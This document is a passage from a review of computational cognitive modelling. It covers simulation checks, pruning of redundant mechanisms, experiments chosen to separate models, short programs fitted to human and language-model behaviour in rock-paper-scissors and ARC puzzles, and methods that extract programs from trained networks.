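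Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, proposed a further test, in which the fitted model makes its own choices and researchers check whether those choices show the effect the experiment was about. They would reject a model that fails this test, however well it scores against its rivals.

Their example is a reversal task in which one symbol wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 15 trials. They simulated choices from a noisy Q-learner and fitted two simple models to them. The first tends to stay with a symbol after a win and switch after a loss. The second repeats its previous choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. The repetition model had the better likelihood, but when both models generated their own choices in the task, the repetition model could not follow the reversal.

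Likelihood and simulation can disagree like this because scoring gives the model the person's real history before every trial. If someone repeats 85% of their choices, a model that always predicts an 85% chance of repetition has an NLL of 0.42 per choice, against 0.69 for guessing. It can do this without learning from the rewards because the person's last choice already reflects them. When the model is simulated on its own, it switches at random on 15% of trials, regardless of which symbol is winning.

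Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 studies from leading journals and estimated that up to 82% of those using computational models reported no simulations. Their paper also shows that checking simulations for only one effect can miss a model's failure on another. In a second example, a model that chose from a weighted average of recent choices beat a standard Q-learner on likelihood but could not reproduce the reversal. The Q-learner reproduced the reversal but missed a dependence between successive choices that noise had put into the data.

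Prediction is still a necessary test. A model that gives the true probabilities has the lowest possible expected NLL, so with enough data and well-estimated parameters, the right model can't consistently predict new choices worse than a rival. A simulation test checks only the effects that researchers chose to look for. If two models both reproduce all of those effects, the one that predicts better has probably captured something else in the behaviour. The paper's guidelines include both kinds of test. Researchers first simulate the rival models to confirm that the task can separate them, then run the experiment, compare the models' likelihoods (preferably on held-out data), and simulate again with the fitted parameters.

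Neither test distinguishes models that are exactly equivalent. The value learner and a memory learner with unlimited memory would produce the same simulated choices and get the same score.

### Reading a program and checking what it implies

Kasenberg and colleagues simulated each of their fitted programs on the sessions of the subject it was fitted to. When the program made the same choice as the subject, it received the same reward. Otherwise, the simulation gave it a reward that the experiment could have given. They then ran the same regression on the real and simulated choices to measure how much the choices and rewards of each recent trial affected the next choice. The two sets of coefficients matched closely for the best-fitting programs, but the handcrafted models missed many features of the real coefficients.

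A readable program allows a stronger check, because someone can work out what it implies and look for that in the data. In the programs for the four-key task, the latest reward replaces the pressed key's value, while the values of the other keys drift towards an average of recent rewards. Suppose a person presses a key twice and gets 80 points and then 60. The key's value would be the same if the first press had earned 40 points, because only the latest reward sets it. But the 80 raises the average, so the other keys look more attractive than they would after 40 and 60. A higher latest reward should therefore encourage people to stay, and higher earlier rewards should all encourage them to switch.

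Kasenberg and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts whether a person repeats their choice from the rewards of the last ten trials. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a higher reward on the most recent trial, but less likely to after higher rewards two to ten trials back. In the handcrafted model's simulated choices, higher rewards on those earlier trials did not make switching more likely.

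This agrees with the finding of Eckstein and colleagues that people are more likely to press a key a third time after 40 and 60 than after 80 and 60. They described people as acting as if a trend will continue. In the programs, the effect instead arises because a good result on one key makes the others look better. The programs therefore predict an effect even when the 80 points came from another key, which a trend in one key's rewards can't explain. The regression has separate terms for rewards from the same key and from other keys, so researchers can compare the two explanations on existing data.

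A second prediction comes from two of the simplified programs, in which the tendency to repeat a key resets to zero as soon as the person presses another key. People sometimes pressed one key several times in a row, then another key once, then went straight back to the first. These returns became more common as the first run grew to about five presses, then less common for longer runs. In the handcrafted model's simulations, they kept becoming more common as the run got longer.

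These checks are good evidence that the programs describe real patterns in the choices, but weaker evidence about mechanism. The patterns come from the same experiment that the search used, so a program that predicts those choices well should capture some of their regularities. The researchers also chose the reset rule for their hand-assembled program partly because it did well on the measure of returns, so that program's success on this measure is not independent evidence. Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as candidate hypotheses that may not match the mechanisms in the brain.

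### Removing parts that do nothing

A program can contain a mechanism that contributes nothing to its predictions, so researchers should check whether each part matters before treating the program as a theory. In the two-stage task, the programs fitted to rats' behaviour typically computed both model-based values, which use the task's transitions, and model-free values, which don't. Kasenberg and colleagues found that they could usually delete the model-free values with little or no loss of fit. Someone who only read the code might conclude that the rats use both kinds of learning.

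Deleting one part at a time can mislead if two parts do the same job, because removing either doesn't lower the fit, although removing both would lower it a lot. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* describes a way around this for the models found by its system, Auto-Psych. A language-model agent rewrites the winning model so that every mechanism has a switch. The procedure tries removing each mechanism, keeps the best of the reduced models, and repeats from there. It stops when the next removal lowers cross-validated fit by two standard errors.

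Auto-Psych's best model of reference games had 17 parameters. In these games, a person works out which of several pictured objects a speaker means. Removing the first five mechanisms barely changed the fit. One of them depended on whether a picture was in colour or monochrome, and the experiment had no monochrome pictures. After that, the fit fell quickly, and the reduced model still had more parameters than any of the published models the search started from, so much of the extra complexity helped prediction. But by the arithmetic above, the same stopping rule could also remove a mechanism that matters only in a rare situation.

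Parameters can be redundant too. Suppose a Q-learner whose values start at zero multiplies every reward by a scale $s$ before learning, and its softmax rule multiplies the values by $\beta$. These two parameters affect the choices only through their product $s\beta$, so $s = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ score exactly the same as $s = 3$ and $\beta = 2$. A researcher who compared $\beta$ between patients and healthy people would be comparing numbers that the data don't determine.

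DisCo, the search described in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, removes such parameters while it runs. Its Cleaner component looks for parameters that barely vary between people and for pairs with a correlation above 0.9, then prompts a language model to remove or merge them. Its Validator rejects invalid programs, such as those that use the choice they are predicting.

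The researchers applied DisCo to three tasks. In the first, 548 people did the two-stage planning task. In the second, 386 people chose among three options, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the good option changed every 15 trials. In the third, 1,358 people said whether they had seen a word before.

They then switched off the two components on the planning task. Without the Validator, up to 17.8% of accepted programs gave different answers to the same input, and up to 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. In searches that started from a simple model-free learner, switching off both components also raised the standard deviation of the BIC across five runs from 2 to 66.

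The programs found without the Validator were also less consistent in what their parameters meant. Earlier studies had found that older people rely less on planning in this task and people with higher IQ scores rely on it more. In all three example runs with the Validator, the program's planning weight fell with age (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and rose with IQ (0.12 to 0.19). The inverse temperature also rose with IQ. Without the Validator, one example run gave the same pattern, but in another the inverse temperature fell with IQ and the planning weight had no significant link to age or IQ. A parameter called $\gamma$ rose with age in one run and fell with age in another.

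The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, and correlations of 0.2 account for only about 4% of the variation between people. But a link to age or IQ is useful evidence because the search used neither, so a better fit to the choices can't explain it.

There are two rival theories of behaviour in the three-option task. The standard model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, which psychologists often interpret as sensitivity to gains and losses. The program DisCo found has a single learning rate, and the values of unchosen options decay. DisCo's models averaged a BIC of 71 to 74 on new people, depending on where the search started, against 76 for the standard model. If the forgetting account is right, some people who seem to care too much about losses may instead forget faster. The DisCo paper derives a prediction that could decide between the two theories. Under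 the forgetting account, when the good option changes, people should be slower to find the new one the longer they have left it unchosen.

### Experiments designed to separate models

More data of the same kind may never show which model is right. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested how often the best-predicting model is the true one, for neural networks used as models of biological representation. It compared the networks by fitting a linear readout from each to the responses. When one of the networks had generated the data, this method identified it less than 80% of the time at best. A more flexible readout predicted better but made the networks harder to tell apart. The paper suggests choosing the stimuli on which the networks' responses should differ most.

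A standard measure of how well a question separates models is its expected information gain. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty about which model is right, minus the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the answer:

$$\text{gain} = U_0 - \sum_a p_a\, U_a$$

$U_0$ is the uncertainty before the question, in bits, $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$, and $U_a$ is the uncertainty after that answer. With two equally plausible models, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If both models predict 70% "yes" to a question, the answer doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If one predicts 80% and the other 30%, "yes" makes the first model 73% likely and "no" makes it 22% likely. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.81 bits, so the question reduces it by 0.19 bits on average.

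The best question for separating the value learner from the memory learner gives only about 0.002 bits per answer, less than a hundredth as much. After a long run of wins on the left followed by three trials without a win, the value learner goes left 55% of the time and the memory learner 50%. Better experimental design makes little difference for models this similar.

Auto-Psych keeps a list of rival models, uses expected information gain to choose the questions that best separate them, puts them to people online, and uses the answers to write new models. In one application, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In the reference games, the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,108 new people, choosing half of the questions by information gain and half at random. The best models from two of the three runs predicted these answers significantly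 better than the strongest model the search had started from, but the best model from the third did not.

On a third task, the number game, the system used existing answers from a large dataset. Two of its final models nearly tied, though their names suggest quite different ways of thinking. "Exception-weighted rules" predicted best on questions that no run had used, while "three-example memory + doubt" predicted better on the questions the runs had used.

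*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* describes AutoCog, a system that keeps two theories at a time and designs each experiment so that their predictions differ. It compares the theories by the choices they generate, without fitting any parameters to the new data, and rewrites the one that does worse.

The researchers first tested AutoCog on simulated choices from known strategies. Without added noise, the better of its two final theories reproduced the true strategy's choices almost exactly. Yet a language model rated the similarity between the final theories' mechanisms and the true one at an average of only 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell to 0.53 when the researchers replaced three-quarters of the choices with coin flips.

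AutoCog then ran ten online experiments in which people chose between products rated by several experts of differing reliability. Its two final theories tied, with a mean squared error of 0.0180 each. The first theory is that each extra point in a rating matters less than the one before, and the second is that people consider only whether a rating reaches some threshold. The researchers preferred the first because 20% of its predictions were close to 50:50, compared with 54% of the second's.

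A preregistered study with new participants tested the first theory. On questions built to separate it from three older theories, people's choices matched it 26 to 36 percentage points more often than they matched the older ones. Other questions set a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale against one at the high end, for example a product rated 1, 4, 2 and 2 against one rated 0, 5, 2 and 2. Under the first theory, the step from 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 4 to 5, so people should favour the low-end advantage. They chose it 58% of the time across all such questions. A third prediction, that raising all the ratings should weaken preferences, had weaker support. Choices of the favoured option fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

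But the three older theories did not include the threshold theory that had tied with the winner. Someone who wants every rating to be at least 1 would also prefer 1, 4, 2 and 2, because the other product has a 0. If most people's thresholds are 1 or 2, the threshold theory also predicts the weaker preferences at higher ratings. A better test would offer the same person a one-point advantage at every level, from 0 against 1 up to 4 against 5. Only one of these steps should matter to each person if the threshold theory is right, whereas every step should matter, each a little less than the last, if returns diminish.

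Experiments chosen to separate theories also compare only the theories on the list. If all of them are wrong, the questions that best separate them may not reveal what they share. The Auto-Psych paper cites simulations in which random experiments sometimes led to better estimates of the truth. *Toward an automated science of the mind* adds that choosing experiments to separate theories favours unusual cases that are informative but theoretically dull. Auto-Psych's own choices tend toward such cases, since 453 of its 576 pairs of coin-flip sequences had the longest sequences allowed.

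### Recording the brain

Recordings of brain activity can sometimes distinguish two models that choices alone can't. *Toward an automated science of the mind* suggests requiring models to predict both choices and brain activity, because each model specifies internal variables such as values and prediction errors. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) states that two models that are indistinguishable on choices can be told apart exactly when, given those choices, they imply different distributions of the variables that brain activity encodes.

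The value learner and the memory learner compute the same value for each key just before a choice, so recording that value won't separate them. The value learner also computes a prediction error after each outcome, which the memory learner doesn't need, and the memory learner stores the last three outcomes separately. Recording the prediction error or the stored outcomes could separate the models, if the researcher already knows which signal encodes them.

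Most of Kasenberg and colleagues' monkey programs store novelty separately from expected reward, whereas the handcrafted model combines the two. If the programs are right, novelty and reward should have separate neural correlates, and disrupting the region that tracks novelty should reduce the monkeys' preference for new images without impairing their learning about rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, but the evidence in their paper comes only from the monkeys' choices.

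## Can the behaviour of AI systems be described by short programs?

Checking a program that describes a monkey's behaviour against the monkey's brain takes surgery and a good guess about where to record. Programs that describe AI systems are easier to check, because researchers can read every number inside an open network and ask it exactly the same question a thousand times. So far, though, most attempts to describe an AI system with a short program have used only its choices, as with people and animals.

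### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

Wang and colleagues ran their AlphaEvolve search on games of rock-paper-scissors played by people and by four language models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. A game lasts 300 rounds, and a win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The human data come from an earlier experiment with 411 people and 129,087 choices. Each language model played 20 games against each of the same 15 bots, for a total of 90,000 choices per model.

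Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and play whatever beats the move they expect next. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds, and one who works out the bot's pattern can win far more.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. Against the fixed-rule bots, these models found the pattern sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

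The search used only the odd-numbered games. Each program had at most ten parameters, with one set for all the people and one for each language model. On the even-numbered games, the best programs predicted all five kinds of player better than a learning model from behavioural game theory. They tied with an RNN on people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it on the other three language models.

Wang and colleagues then picked one program per player to study, the simplest that scored within 0.005 of the best on the even-numbered games. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash has a normalized likelihood of 0.491, against 0.333 for guessing. At that level, a gap of 0.005 is about 3% of the program's improvement over guessing. Over a whole game, the gap adds up to about 3 nats, so the rule can accept a program that gives a typical game a twentieth of the probability that the best program gives it.

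The rule uses the evaluation score to choose the program, so that score is no longer an unbiased test of the program. Wang and colleagues also used the even-numbered games to pick the best of three search runs and the best of three RNNs. The bias is probably small, since they made only a few choices among programs with ten parameters, and the programs and RNNs had the same advantage. Testing on new games would fix the problem, and this would be easy at least for the language models, which can play another 300 games on request.

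The programs have a lot in common. Each learns values for the three moves and keeps a record of what the opponent has played. They differ in the size of that record:

| Player | Record of the opponent | Numbers in the record | Numbers the whole program carries | Best program against RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often each move came up | 3 | 33 | Tie |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move came up | 3 | 10 | Tie |
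| Gemini 2.5 Flash | How often each move followed each other move | 9 | 38 | Program wins |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often each move followed each other move | 9 | 38 | Program wins |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move followed each pair of moves | 27 | 57 | Program wins |

The last two columns suggest that the RNN sometimes did worse than the programs because it could carry too little information from round to round. No network tested had more than two layers of 16 units, so none could carry more than 32 numbers, and the RNN did worse on exactly the three players whose programs carry the most. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the RNN's worse results to overfitting, which is plausible because each network trained on only 22,500 choices by a language model. A unit can hold more than one piece of information, so the pattern isn't proof that the networks were too small, but it would be worth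 testing larger ones before treating these RNNs' accuracy as an upper limit on prediction.

A language model doesn't need a stand-in, because researchers can repeat the same query. Wang and colleagues sent each round as a separate query containing the rules and all the earlier rounds. Sending one of these queries 100 times would estimate the model's choice probabilities to within about 5 percentage points. Doing this for 1,000 rounds would take 100,000 queries, only slightly more than the original dataset, and would estimate the entropy of the model's choices, which researchers can almost never measure in human learning tasks.

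### Does a larger record explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they keep a more complex model of the opponent. For example, one bot always plays the move that beats its own last move. It cycles through rock, paper and scissors, so it plays each a third of the time, and counting how often it plays each move doesn't help predict the next one. A player who keeps nine counts, one for each possible pair of consecutive moves, soon learns that paper follows rock and can use this to win about nine rounds in ten.

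But the human program can beat this bot too. It keeps a three-number record of the opponent's moves, with more weight on recent ones. It uses this record and the player's own last move to look up values in a 27-entry table. If the weight on the latest move is high enough, the record is nearly a copy of that move, and the table stores how well each reply to it has scored. So the value table can hold some of the information that the Gemini programs keep in the opponent record.

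The bots that people struggled against are also evidence against the explanation. People did no better than chance against two bots of medium complexity, and the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 outperformed people most clearly against those two. These bots choose their next move based on who won the last round. A record of only the opponent's moves doesn't show who won, so it can't predict such a bot unless the player already wins nearly every round. The value table shows who won because it includes both players' last moves.

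The programs for all four language models also adjust the values of the moves the player didn't choose, whereas the human program updates only the value of the chosen move. Adjusting the other values would speed up learning, which might partly explain why the stronger models did better at it. It can't be the full explanation, since GPT OSS 120B's program does the same.

One way to settle this would be to let the programs play the bots themselves and swap their records. Wang and colleagues ran a weaker test. They replayed the real games, gave the program the true history before each round, and sampled one move from its predictions. The resulting win rates were close to the real ones, but when the history came from a player who had already worked out how to beat the bot, the program didn't have to work it out itself.

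The comparison with people also has two confounds. First, the language models saw a complete written log of the game before every move, while people saw the result of each round and a count of the rounds played, and had to remember the rest. A log should produce a larger record of the opponent whatever the player's strategic ability. Second, the human program describes an average, since most people played one game and Wang and colleagues fitted all of them together. If some people track which move follows which and others only count, a program fitted to the mixture may show the simpler record.

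The finding that the players behave differently still stands. When Wang and colleagues refitted each program to every other player's games, the human program predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the reverse was also true. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another well, falling short of the best by 0 to 0.017. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about mechanism rather than established accounts of it.

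### Programs that must reproduce a wrong answer

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used a different standard. They required their programs to produce the exact answer a person gave, and they considered only wrong answers.

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid, filling in the result cell by cell. LeGris and colleagues had answers from over 1,700 people to 800 puzzles. After they removed probable mouse slips, blank grids and copies of the input, 6,261 distinct wrong answers remained.

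For each wrong answer, they gave a language model that answer, the puzzle and a correct program for the puzzle. The model proposed 15 sets of changes in all, each limited to two, four or eight lines of the program. They ran each altered program and kept it if it produced the person's answer. On grids of ten or more cells, they allowed up to two wrong cells if no other candidate came closer, so a program counted as reproducing an answer may not match it exactly.

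The programs account for 49% of the human errors, counting repeated answers each time they occurred. The median distinct error has two programs that reproduce it. On half of the puzzles, LeGris and colleagues also searched every possible one-line change, nearly 17 million candidates. That search reached only 26%, against 52.5% for the language model.

In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most common wrong answer comes from colouring the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the reproduced errors have programs that fit only some of the examples, and on the same half of the puzzles these programs matched the first examples more than twice as often as the last. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop early. LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers tend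 to put the simpler examples first, which could also explain this.

The error programs were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on puzzles with human-written solutions. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues ran it again on correct answers, which shortened those programs by 5%. The remaining 14 points suggest that people settle on rules simpler than the true one. But the method would tend to miss errors that come from overcomplicating a rule.

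### People and machines on the same puzzles

LeGris and colleagues did the same for two language models that reason step by step before answering, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The last column shows how much shorter the programs for errors were than the programs for correct answers, on puzzles that people and all the machines sometimes got wrong.

| Machine | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening |
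|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT OSS 120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT OSS 120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |

People solved 59.9% of the problems on a single attempt. When a machine reasons less, its wrong rules are simpler. The most common mistake for both people and machines was to apply the right operation with the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

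The differences between human and machine errors are smaller. Machines' programs more often contained an extra arithmetic step (10 to 16% of errors, against about 5% for people), and people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in their programs. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers told them apart 65 to 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For the two machines that outperformed people, this fell to between 57 and 63%, which is not reliably better than chance.

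Even this difference may come partly from the method. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the programs for the human errors on these puzzles, but it was no longer available for the machines' errors, so Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those. A classifier could pick up differences in how the two models write programs. The low figures for the two best machines suggest that this effect is small, because Flash wrote their programs too. People and machines also find different puzzles hard, and this result doesn't depend on the programs. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between machines.

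### Exact reproduction and likelihood

A program that must reproduce an answer exactly can be judged on one response, whereas the likelihood of a bandit model means little until it is computed over hundreds of choices, because each choice has only a few possible answers. A program that always presses the same one of four keys will match about a quarter of random choices. A 3 by 3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, so a program that reproduces a person's wrong answer probably captures something about how they reached it.

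But the language model saw the answer first, and nothing was held out. A typical correct program has about 42,000 possible one-line changes and hundreds of millions of two-line changes, so some wrong answers will match a slightly altered program whether or not a rule produced them. The control run on correct answers measures how much the method shortens programs, but not how often it would succeed on a wrong answer that nobody gave. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how impressive 49% is. Coverage was highest for the weakest system, which also made the most errors that fit no recognisable category, so high coverage alone does not indicate orderly reasoning.

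Likelihood tests a model on new choices and gives credit for well-judged uncertainty, but it doesn't work for programs that output a single answer. Such a program gives every other answer a probability of zero, so its negative log-likelihood becomes infinite at the first miss. Exact reproduction of answers could also be tested on new choices if each person solved a second grid from the same puzzle. A program written to reproduce a person's wrong answer on the first grid would then have to predict their answer on the second.

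Reproducing an answer doesn't identify the program behind it, because different programs can give the same answer, just as different models can tie on likelihood. For example, a solver may leave the centre of a 3 by 3 square unpainted because they recolour only background cells, or because they forget the step that fills the inside. LeGris and colleagues tested this by planting 148 errors with known programs. When the search could change up to three lines, it reproduced all but one of the errors but found the planted program only about two-thirds of the time.

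### Extracting a program from the network itself

A program fitted to a language model's outputs need not match what happens inside the network. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the programs update a stored record after every round, but the language model carries over only the text of the game. If it uses anything like a table of the opponent's moves, it has to rebuild that table from the text every round.

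Another line of work starts from the network's internals. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that turns a trained RNN into Python code. The researchers trained RNNs on 62 small tasks with exact answers, such as adding two binary numbers digit by digit. For each task, MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets everything right and simplifies its weights. It then examines the internal states the network passes through.

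In the network that adds binary numbers, these states fall into four tight clusters, as two bits would produce. MIPS labels the clusters with bits, tabulates how the bits change with each pair of input digits, and searches for the shortest formulas that give the same table. If $c$ and $d$ are the input digits and $b$ is one of the two stored bits, the output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the new value of $b$ is 1 when at least two of them are. For example, with $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, the output is 0 and the new $b$ is 1. This is ordinary carrying, which the network learned without being shown the method.

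MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when shown example inputs and outputs, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their RNNs couldn't learn perfectly, so in the 30 tasks that MIPS failed, a network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't turn it into code. In some cases the network's internal states were too noisy to label correctly. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored its running totals as continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't convert to whole numbers.

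Later work moved to transformers, the networks behind language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose parts are restricted so that code can be read off after training. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, its programs were perfectly accurate on 20, against 21 for MIPS, and their method could also handle continuous quantities. In one experiment, they trained a network to report the larger of the last two numbers. It normally does this by adding the difference to the earlier number whenever the later one is bigger. When they removed the parts that do arithmetic, the network learned to look back and copy the larger number instead. A program fitted to either network's answers would fit the other's equally well, so outputs alone can't show which method a network uses.

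*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers, trained in the ordinary way, into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Any such network can be translated almost exactly, but the translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then cut every part whose removal barely changes the network's output, which left three lines. One counts how often each character occurs, and the counts directly set the network's score for each character.

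An extraction counted as successful if the short program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded for the networks that had learned eight algorithmic tasks well enough to handle longer inputs than they had trained on, and for 9 of 14 networks that had done the same with artificial languages. It failed for the networks that couldn't handle longer inputs. Those networks probably rely on many rules of thumb that no short program can reproduce, and a language model's rock-paper-scissors strategy may well be similar.

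Nobody has extracted a program like this from a full-sized language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole model could be written as a short program, though parts of it might be. A smaller test is already possible on GPT OSS 120B, because its weights are public. Its rock-paper-scissors program counts the opponent's moves, giving recent ones more weight. Researchers could look for that count in the network's internal activity, change it, and see whether the next move changes as the program predicts. For closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could alter one earlier round in the log and compare how the model's choices and the program's choices change.
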